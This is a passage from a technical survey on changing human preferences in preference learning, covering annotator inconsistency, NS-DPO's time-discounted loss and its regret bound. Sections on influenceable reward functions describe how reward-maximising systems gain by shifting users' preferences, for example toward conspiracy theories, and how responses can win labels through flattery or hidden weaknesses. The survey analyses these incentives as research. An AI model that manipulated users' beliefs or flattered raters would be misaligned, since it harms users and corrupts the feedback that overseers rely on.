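Few preference datasets contain repeated questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

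Under the Bradley–Terry model, people can switch their answers on about a third of the pairs without changing their preferences. Someone with a fixed reward function who chooses $y_1$ 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at annotators who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 involved no real preference and 14 involved one that the annotator had constructed on the spot. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. The proportions can't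 be generalized to all ratings, because these cases were selected for their inconsistency, and the researchers classified them based on their own reading of the content.

Random errors that favour neither response shrink the fitted reward gap but do not change the ranking. Other kinds of inconsistency can change the result. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

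### The kidney-allocation study

The most detailed evidence on repeated comparisons comes from medicine. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including dependents, years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis includes only the 404 who completed at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

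Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four against four. For example, one patient had waited longer, could work more hours and had no criminal record, while the other had more dependents and more years to gain.

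Response stability is the share of showings on which a participant gave their more common answer. On average, people departed from that answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often on the hard ones. These rates aren't directly comparable with the chatbot retest, which measures how often two answers differ. A person who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 32 per cent of the time, which matches the retest. Response stability also overstates how consistent erratic people are. Someone who answered ten showings by coin flip would score 0.62 on average, not 0.5.

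Participants' choices were less stable when a scenario was difficult for them, when they weighed many features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the switching is not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because they measure difficulty by how close the two patients' Bradley–Terry scores are, and the Bradley–Terry model already predicts more switching when scores are close.

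### Measuring a change in how people decide

To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement beyond what chance would produce,

$$
\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},
$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which two sessions' models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and chance would give 50, model stability is 0.70.

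Agreement between the models fitted to a person's different sessions fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a rank correlation of $-0.12$), which is evidence that preferences changed a little. Because each model was fitted to 60 noisy choices, two sessions' models would disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences stayed the same, but if the noise were constant, that disagreement would not grow with the gap.

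Splitting participants at the median of each measure gives four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Change across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at the start, with growing reliance on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same shift, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little, with many features in use throughout |
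| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large movements in the weights of many features |

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. One was a small network that scores patients and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They describe it as an adaptation of DPO, but it has no reference policy and works like a reward model. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors than the small network for all four groups.

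Much of the 16-point gap may not be due to changing preferences. If a person follows a settled preference on 80 per cent of occasions, even a perfect model will get 20 per cent of the answers wrong. Error that grows with time is a better sign of change. For the people unstable on both measures, a network trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. The trend was clear after training on the first, third or fourth session, but not quite significant after the second ($p=0.06$).

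The study gives good reason to expect noisy labels on close comparisons in chatbot annotation, even from attentive people. It doesn't show how fast preferences about chatbots drift, because the five sessions took about eight days on average and at most about two weeks. That is too short for new norms, or new expectations of what a chatbot can do, to have much effect. The study's eight listed features are also far simpler than the two pages of text a chatbot annotator might compare. Two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session, so those who stayed may be unusually steady.

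### Chatbots that change their users

Longer studies have found changes with a clear direction, which noise would not produce. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The versions differed in how strongly they sought or avoided a relationship with the user. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, both because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and because ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. Over the same month, participants became sadder about conversations ending, more so with the relationship-seeking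 versions.

A developer who collected labels on the first day would therefore overestimate how much users would like the warm style a month later. Helpfulness ratings did not shift this way, so early labels may be more reliable for some qualities than for others.

Using an AI can also change people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI afterwards, even if they had first asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. These are preferences about whom to talk to, which may not change in the same way as preferences between two answers.

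### When the reward function is part of the state

If people change, and the system helps to change them, a developer has to decide which of their preferences the system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the question precise with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state $\omega$, which covers anything that affects how he or she evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods. (They write $\theta$ for $\omega$.) After action $a_t$, both parts of the state can change:

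$$
(s_{t+1},\omega_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\omega_t,a_t).
$$

Each $\omega$ has its own reward function $R_\omega$, so the same action can be good by one and bad by another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state | Reward for leaving him alone | Reward for showing conspiracies |
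|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | $-100$ |
| Influenced | $-100$ | 100 |

Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total of 30 to being left alone and $-300$ to a stream of conspiracies. Influenced Bob gives $-300$ to being left alone and 300 to the conspiracies. No policy is best for both, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They compare eight possible targets, and the table shows what the system should do under each if Bob starts in his natural state.

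| Target | Preferences that count | Show conspiracies? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Those he holds at each step | Yes | Can reward changing him |
| Final | Those he ends up with | Yes | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial | Those he starts with | No | Can lock him into old preferences |
| Natural | Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
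| Current, without influence | Current ones, if they develop as they would have without the system | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | No | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody must justify the pick |
| Unambiguous improvement | All of them, and none may do worse than under inaction | No | Often permits only inaction |

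Serving Bob's initial preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one, although it looks safe in this example. Serving initial preferences can even lead people to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant helps him become a poet, and he then hates being one.

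The target based on current preferences has a further problem when the rewards come from pairwise comparisons. It adds up rewards from different cognitive states, but the comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each state's rewards, just as they do for each annotator type. For example, adding 100 to both of natural Bob's rewards changes none of his choices. But leaving him alone for three steps would then give a total reward of 330, compared with 200 for showing him conspiracies, so the recommendation reverses.

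### How a system gains by changing people

Under the target of current preferences, influencing Bob lowers the reward at first and raises it later. The first conspiracy theory earns $-100$, whereas leaving him alone would earn 10. Every later one earns 100 instead of 10. Over $H$ steps, influence earns $100H-200$ and leaving him alone earns $10H$, so influence earns more when $H$ is at least 3. An algorithm that searches for the highest total reward will favour the policy that changes Bob, even if the system has no aim of manipulating anyone, because his later ratings are part of the total.

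Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two cognitive states with a one-way, predictable switch between them. If the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best without it, influence is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough.

A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create another. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward than news but makes readers distrust later recommendations. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it.

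### Policies trained once on a fixed dataset

DPO on a fixed dataset gives the policy no incentive to influence users' preferences now for better ratings later. Annotators gave every label before training began, so the policy's outputs can't change the labels, and the loss includes no later ratings from users.

Influence can still enter through the labels. Annotators choose after reading both responses, so a response may win because it influenced them, for example by flattering them or by sounding authoritative while hiding a weakness. DPO then makes such responses more likely. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to serving final preferences if each token counts as a step, because annotators judge with opinions already shaped by the text. If each turn of a conversation counts as a step, they compare it to the myopic target. Both comparisons also apply to DPO, which uses the same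 kind of labels. If annotators instead judge whole conversations, DPO can also learn slower forms of persuasion from a fixed dataset when these appear in the winning conversations.

If the new labels in iterative DPO come from the policy's own users, the policy can influence the preferences it is later trained on. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that a repeated choice may reflect earlier exposure to a system as well as a prior preference. Each round of DPO fits only recorded labels, so it isn't optimized to change users' preferences, but changes can accumulate over several rounds.

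Never retraining also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system tied closely to people's past preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as society changes.

### Choosing among past, present and later preferences

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle the choice. They retell Bob's example with the same numbers, but now an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once energised she wants to be nudged at all times. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but disapprove of converting Bob. A rule based only on the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so telling them apart requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate.

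Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their data. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case their earlier choices deserve more weight, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which favours the later ones. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend collecting reasons as well. But reasons may not show which explanation is right either. Among those who finished all five sessions, the people with the steadiest answers gave importance scores that matched their choices least well, probably because they listed more features than they used.

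One response is to limit a system's influence without deciding which changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps how far a system may shift a person's preferences in one step and in total. This would slow Bob's conversion, but it would also slow a tutor who is helping a pupil come to enjoy mathematics.

The unambiguous improvement target allows any influence that every version of the person would accept over inaction. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may then encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, the target allows only inaction. The target is probably too strict for a general-purpose assistant, which can hardly answer a question without affecting what people think.

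Developers choose which preferences to follow whenever they combine old and new labels. Giving newer comparisons more weight, for instance, favours later preferences. That makes sense if the facts have changed or people have reconsidered. But if an earlier version of the policy caused the shift, the newer labels partly reflect that policy's influence.

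## Discounting old comparisons in a fixed dataset

Suppose a developer has decided to follow people's current preferences but has a single dataset that annotators labelled over two years. DPO gives the oldest and newest labels the same weight. Training on only last month's labels would avoid the outdated ones but throw away most of the data. A compromise is to keep every label and give the older ones less weight.

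The statistical model for this comes from sports rankings, where teams improve and decline. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model makes the reward depend on the time $t$ as well as on the response:

$$
p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t)-r(x,y_2,t)\big).
$$

At any moment this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But one round of matches is too little data to fit it, and a team that sat out the round would have no score. In *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore use matches from neighbouring rounds too. To estimate the teams' strengths at time $t$, they fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that gives more weight to matches closer to $t$. They assume that winning probabilities change smoothly. They choose how quickly the weights fall by cross-validation, trying several settings and keeping the one that best predicts matches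 left out of the fit. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) uses the same kind of smoothing, and notes that other researchers have fitted the model with Bayesian methods.

### Deriving the discounted loss

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the dynamic model to DPO. In its method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), each record must also include the time step $t_i$ at which the annotator made the choice. The steps run from 1 to $T-1$, and $T$ is the present, when people will use the policy. The aim is still to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty, but with the reward at time $T$, $r(x,y,T)$.

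The reference policy and the distribution of prompts stay the same over time, so if every label came from step $T$, the DPO derivation would go through unchanged. But a label from step $t$ depends on $r(x,y,t)$, which may be different. Son and colleagues fit the present reward to all the labels anyway, and multiply each record's loss by a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}}(\theta)=\sum_i-\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).
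$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step have weight 1, labels one step older have weight $\gamma$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO. Replacing the present reward with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is exact, as in DPO, but the weighting is an approximation because it treats an old label as weak evidence about the present without modelling how the reward has changed since.

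The discount also multiplies each pair's gradient. With $\gamma=0.95$, a pair labeled at the latest step that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 has its gradient multiplied by 0.12. A pair labeled 50 steps earlier that the policy ranks wrongly by the same margin has its gradient multiplied by $0.88\times0.95^{50}\approx0.07$, so it has less influence than the new pair even though the policy gets it wrong.

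$\gamma$ is easier to interpret through its half-life, the age at which a label counts half as much as a new one. This is about 7 steps for $\gamma=0.9$, 14 for 0.95 and 69 for 0.99. The half-life in calendar time depends on the length of a step, so $\gamma=0.95$ gives about three months with weekly steps and two weeks with daily steps. A developer who switches from weekly to daily steps has to replace 0.95 with $0.95^{1/7}\approx0.993$ to keep the same half-life.

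NS-DPO adds almost no compute to DPO, only one multiplication per record, but its discount weights shrink the loss. With 100 equal steps and $\gamma=0.95$, the average weight is 0.20, so the average gradient is much smaller than DPO's at the same learning rate. Son and colleagues rescale the gradients in their synthetic experiments to make the comparison with DPO fair.

The NS-DPO paper compares the method with two simpler ways of using dates. Sliding-window DPO (SW-DPO) trains on the last $w$ steps with equal weights and drops everything earlier. tDPO adds the time step to the prompt and trains with the ordinary DPO loss. In principle, tDPO can keep every label at full weight and learn a different reward for each date. But when people use the policy, the date is always later than any in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate. Adding an annotator group's name to the prompt avoids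 this problem because the same names appear in training and in use.

Windows can also help when a developer converts ratings into comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains agents on scores that people give in real time. Because people's standards drift as they watch, it compares only scores from the same five-second window. It treats differences below 5 per cent of the score range as no preference.

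Some methods look similar but do not discount labels by their date. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) also puts a $\gamma$ in the DPO loss, but uses it to discount later tokens within a response. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a decay over the turns of a conversation.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose annotators compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ equally often in each of 100 time steps. For the first 80 steps, $y_1$ has a reward 1 higher than $y_2$, so annotators prefer it 73 per cent of the time. For the last 20 steps, its reward is 1 lower, and they prefer it 27 per cent of the time. A policy that can fit any preference rate will match the weighted average of the labels.

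The effective number of steps in the table is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of a step. It is the number of equally weighted steps that would give an average just as precise. The last column is the standard error of the fitted rate if each step has one label.

| Treatment of old labels | Fitted rate for $y_1$ | Fitted reward gap | Effective steps | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
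| DPO, all equal | 0.64 | 0.57 | 100 | 0.04 |
| $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 92 | 0.05 |
| Window of 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.19 | 50 | 0.06 |
| $\gamma=0.95$ | 0.43 | $-0.27$ | 39 | 0.07 |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.33 | $-0.73$ | 19 | 0.10 |
| $\gamma=0.8$ | 0.27 | $-0.97$ | 9 | 0.15 |
| Window of 20 steps | 0.27 | $-1.00$ | 20 | 0.10 |
| True present value | 0.27 | $-1.00$ | | |

DPO still ranks $y_1$ first, because four fifths of the labels date from before the change. A discount of $\gamma = 0.95$ puts $y_2$ first, but the fitted gap is only about a quarter of its true size because the old labels still have 35 per cent of the total weight. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 brings the gap closer to its true size but halves the effective amount of data again.

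The order changes once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.968. If a preference reverses to an equal and opposite one after a long stable period, the order changes only when the half-life is shorter than the time since the reversal. If the new preference is weaker than the old one, the half-life has to be shorter still.

Getting the size of the gap wrong usually matters less than getting the order wrong. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained with DPO would produce $y_1$ 99.7 per cent of the time. With $\gamma=0.95$, the policy would produce it 6 per cent of the time, while the correct figure is almost zero.

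The best $\gamma$ also depends on how many labels there are. With one label per step, 0.9 has the smallest total error of the four discounts in the table. With 20 labels per step, the random errors are less than a quarter as large, and 0.8 is better. A window of exactly 20 steps does better than all four discounts, but a developer would have to know when the change happened to choose it. A window 30 steps too long gives the wrong order.

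### The regret bound

Son and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the policy loses by learning from old labels. They measure the loss as regret, $R_T$, which is the average reward at $T$ of the best policy for the KL-penalised objective minus that of the trained policy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The labels follow the dynamic Bradley–Terry model.
- The policies are log-linear, so $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp\big(\phi(x,y)^{\mathsf T}\theta\big)$. The $d$ features in $\phi$ are fixed, and only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$ change.
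- The features, the parameters and the reward all have known limits on their size.
- One parameter vector $\theta_t^*$ describes the best policy at each step. To make it unique, the theorem requires its entries to sum to zero.
- The reference policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. This is the coverage condition.
- Every time step has at least some minimum number of labels and at most some maximum, so the total number of labels, $n$, grows in proportion to $T$.
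- The developer knows a limit $B_T$ on the total drift.

The limit on drift is called the variation budget:

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\lVert\theta_{t+1}^*-\theta_t^*\big\rVert_2\le B_T .
$$

The same budget can cover one large jump or many small shifts in preferences, so the developer does not have to know which kind of change to expect.

The proof splits the error in the estimated parameters into two parts. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and would be there even if nobody changed their mind. Tracking error comes from labels that reflect earlier preferences. In the table above, the random error is the learning error, and the difference between the fitted rate and 0.27 is the tracking error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the parameter error is

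$$
\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac dn}}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\frac{B_T}{T(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac dn}}_{\text{tracking}} .
$$

Son and colleagues measure this error relative to the discounted data. To convert it into regret, they multiply it by a factor of order $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$, because the discounted data cover the features less well than the full dataset does. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore increases the learning part of the regret and reduces the tracking part. They recommend

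$$
\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R_T=\tilde O\big(d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big),
$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

At this $\gamma$, the policy learns mainly from the last $1/(1-\gamma)=\sqrt{dT/B_T}$ steps, a number that grows only as the square root of $T$. Averaging over $\sqrt T$ steps leaves a random error proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, which explains the exponent. If preferences never changed, the usual rate would be $n^{-1/2}$.

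The guarantee improves with more data only if $B_T$ stays the same. This happens when a developer collects more labels over the same calendar period and divides that period into shorter steps. If the developer instead waits for more labels while people's preferences keep changing at a constant pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound gets worse over time.

The theorem itself also has a problem. Suppose preferences stay constant for all $T-1$ steps of data and reverse at step $T$. The budget allows this, but the labels contain no trace of the reversal, so no method could learn about it from any number of labels. The regret would stay the same as $n$ grows, whereas the bound falls to zero. The proof wrongly averages a weight over all the time steps and multiplies the average by the total drift, although the weight is much larger for late changes than for early ones. This step is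 valid when the drift is spread evenly, but it fails when much of the drift comes just before $T$. An older jump, such as the one a fifth of the way back in the example, causes less trouble because the weight of the labels before it goes to zero as $T$ grows.

When drift is spread evenly, the same formula can give a better rate than the theorem's. Setting $1-\gamma$ to $(B_T/T)^{2/3}$ balances the two parts of the regret and gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. Bong and colleagues prove a rate with the same exponent for team strengths that change smoothly, provided the teams play one another about equally often.

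The recommended $\gamma$ is hard to use with a language model. A log-linear policy corresponds to freezing the whole network except for its last layer, but developers normally train much more than that. They also have no practical way to measure $B_T$ in advance. If $d$ is 4,096, the width of the last hidden layer in Llama 2 7B, and $T$ is 101, then $\gamma=0.95$ corresponds to a budget of about 1,000, while a budget of 10 would give $\gamma=0.995$. A developer couldn't tell from a preference dataset which budget is right.

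### Experiments with simulated drift

The synthetic experiment satisfies most of the theorem's assumptions. It uses log-linear policies with 8 features and 16 possible responses, and 20 labels in each of 100 steps. The true parameters stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate gradually by 90 degrees over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. Their entries don't sum to zero, but this apparently did no harm. The test uses 100 new pairs labelled with the parameters at step 101, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

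DPO had the lowest reward accuracy. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, but at higher values it began to behave like DPO. The parameters move a total distance of about 3.14, so the recommended $\gamma$ is $1-\sqrt{3.14/(8\times101)}\approx0.94$, which is within that range.

SW-DPO was more sensitive to its window length. It did best with a window of 33 steps, which covers only the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting labels and reduced accuracy. A window of 10 eventually reached a similar accuracy but took longer to train, as did NS-DPO with a small $\gamma$. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps than even the 33-step window to reach the same accuracy, which Son and colleagues attribute to the information it still gets from older labels.

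The language-model experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, and trained only a small adapter. In each experiment, Son and colleagues spread an existing dataset over 100 time steps and created the drift by changing the source of the labels.

| Prompts and responses | Old labels | New labels | Change | Training pairs | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA survey | US opinion | German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | Gradual, over the middle third | 10,000 | 0.95 |
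| UltraFeedback | PairRM | ArmoRM, another reward model | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues | ArmoRM's helpfulness score | ArmoRM's safety score | Sudden or gradual | 15,000 | Set from the date of the change |

The survey data included only answers whose popularity differed between the two countries by at least 20 percentage points. NS-DPO ranked more than 60 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for DPO and IPO, and its lead over DPO reached nearly 10 points. The test prompts did not appear in the training data, so these results are evidence that the policy learned something general about the newer opinions. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

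The UltraFeedback experiments also varied the share of training pairs on which the old and new reward models disagreed, from 50 to 100 per cent. When nearly all the pairs changed and the change came late, DPO mostly learned the old preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 50 per cent accuracy throughout, and its lead reached about 20 points across the sudden-change experiments. With 500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 20-point gap is far too large to be chance.

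But when the reward models disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO only matched DPO on this dataset. This makes sense, because if 70 per cent of pairs change halfway through, only 35 per cent of all the labels contradict the new preferences, and most still agree with them. NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift. Son and colleagues conclude that a developer who is unsure about drift loses nothing by discounting. The experiment supports this when labels are plentiful and consistent, as its 10,000 labels were, but discounting still shrinks the effective sample, which should reduce accuracy somewhat when labels are scarce.

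The harmlessness experiments gave NS-DPO an advantage that a real developer would not have. For sudden changes at step $t_{\text{cp}}$, Son and colleagues used

$$
\gamma=1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{\text{cp}}} .
$$

For a change at step 81, this gives $\gamma\approx0.76$, so labels from just before the change have a weight of less than 1 per cent. NS-DPO beat DPO and IPO, and its lead was larger when the change was more recent. But someone who knew the date of the change could delete the labels from before it. The UltraFeedback and survey results are better evidence for discounting, because their $\gamma$ did not depend on the date of the change.

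With gradual drift from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than DPO's. The paper's formula for this drift appears to contain a mistake. For steps 33 to 65 it gives the reward as

$$
r_0(x,y)\,\frac{t-33}{33}+r_1(x,y)\Big(1-\frac{t-33}{33}\Big),
$$

where $r_0$ is the helpfulness score and $r_1$ the safety score. Before step 33 the reward is $r_0$, and from step 66 it is $r_1$. At $t=33$ the formula gives $r_1$, so the reward would jump straight to safety, drift back almost all the way to helpfulness, and then jump to safety again at step 66. Swapping the two weights gives the steady change that the text describes, so this is probably a misprint. If the experiment used the formula as printed, NS-DPO's advantage would still be real, because the last 35 steps all use the safety score, but it would not be a result about gradual drift.

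No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. They show that discounting works when most preferences reverse and the reversal is recent, but real preferences may not change this way. The switch from one reward model to another is sudden and affects every annotator at once, and the larger effects occurred only when the models disagreed on most pairs. Keswani and colleagues collected dated choices from real people, which would allow a more realistic test, though their sessions covered two weeks at most.

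The language-model experiments also measure only reward accuracy. A policy can rank held-out pairs correctly and still write poor answers, as the comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning showed. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a preference either. In the example with $y_1$ and $y_2$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ give the same accuracy, although the fitted gaps are $-0.27$ and $-0.97$. It would be more informative to sample answers from the trained policies and ask people, or a judge with the newer preferences, to compare them.

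### Choosing gamma without knowing the date

A developer with real data could choose $\gamma$ by adapting the cross-validation that Bong and colleagues use for sports. The developer would train policies with several values of $\gamma$ on labels up to some recent date, check which policy best predicts the later labels, and then retrain on all the labels with the chosen value.

The held-out labels have to be the latest ones. A random sample from the whole period would favour a $\gamma$ close to 1 because most of its labels would be old. In the example, 80 per cent would come from before the reversal. The developer should compare the logistic loss as well as the accuracy, since the loss depends on the size of the fitted gaps.

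This procedure can still choose a poor $\gamma$ if the latest labels are unusual. If recent annotators were careless, or came from a group that differs from the intended users, the chosen $\gamma$ would fit the policy to those annotators. Discounting assumes that present preferences are the ones to follow, as Son and colleagues acknowledge. They relate their method to the privileged and initial targets of Carroll and colleagues. The developer has picked the present as the privileged time, and future users will get a policy fitted to preferences from their past.

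### When only some preferences change

NS-DPO applies a single discount factor to every topic. People may change their minds about how long an answer should be while still preferring correct arithmetic to incorrect arithmetic. The old labels about arithmetic are then as good as new ones, but NS-DPO discounts them just as heavily as old labels about length. With 100 equal steps and $\gamma=0.95$, the random error on a stable topic is about 60 per cent higher than with DPO, as if the developer had deleted three fifths of the labels.

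Discounting also weakens training on topics without recent labels. A label that is 90 steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.01, so it hardly affects training, and the policy stays close to the reference policy on that topic. This happens because a language model shares its parameters between topics and trains for a limited number of steps. If a policy could adjust every probability separately, giving all the labels for a pair the same small weight would not change the best fit, because the weight would cancel. A developer could use a separate $\gamma$ for each topic, or discount only topics where old and new labels disagree. Either approach would need enough dated labels on every topic to tell a real change from noise.

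In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) object to uniform forgetting for this reason. Their system uses a small network to choose which of several chatbots' responses to show a user, and learns from the user's rating of that response. It tracks its certainty along each direction of its feature space and explores more where it is less certain. Uniform discounting lowers certainty in every direction, whereas PEARL lowers it only along the direction of a prediction that was unexpectedly wrong. They estimate that if about 5 of 128 directions have changed, uniform discounting must add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as PEARL does to have the same effect on those five.

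The test used ratings from PRISM, with the ratings of half the users inverted. The average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Always the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |

A discount factor of 0.99 per update caused too much forgetting and scored about 6 points below PEARL, while a factor of 0.999 did no better than no forgetting. When preferences were stable, PEARL scored 0.681, and always choosing the highest predicted rating scored 0.684.

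These results suggest that uniform forgetting can do considerable harm, but they are only indirect evidence about NS-DPO. The windows and discounts here applied to the system's estimates of its own certainty, whereas NS-DPO discounts labels in the training loss. The drift was also simulated, and it affected only some users. Those users' ratings reversed on every topic, so the experiment did not test someone who changes their mind about length but not about accuracy.

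Some other approaches avoid estimating a single present reward from old data. The distributionally robust DPO of Xu and colleagues needs no dates, but it guards against changes in any direction, so it can't use evidence in the dataset about which way preferences are moving. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study agents that balance several goals whose importance changes with circumstances. Their agent infers the goals' current weights from recent interactions and adapts its behaviour to them.

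*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a reward model a few recent comparisons in its input, so that it can infer the current reward without retraining. The paper proves that when the new preferences are unlike any seen in training, binary choices alone are not enough to infer the reward, even with unlimited data. Adding people's response times makes this inference possible in theory, much as they can reveal a divided population.

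All fixed-dataset methods can correct only for preference changes that happened before training. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for a simple case with two actions, where the user's preferred action switches at an unknown time. If a policy never uses feedback after acting, its number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If each mistake reveals the right action, a policy that updates after its first mistake following a switch makes only about one mistake per switch.

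## Updating a policy as new preferences arrive

A deployed chatbot keeps producing new labels, and its developer may retrain it on them every month. Each time, the developer must choose which labels to train on and which policy to use as the reference. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO typically uses the previous round's policy as the reference. That can work well while preferences are stable, but it causes problems when they reverse.

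### What the choice of reference does

Suppose every round has enough labels and training to reach the best policy exactly, and the labels in round $t$ follow the reward $r_t$. If the reference is always the previous policy, the formula for the best policy gives

$$
\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\pi_N(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^N r_t(x,y)\Big).
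$$

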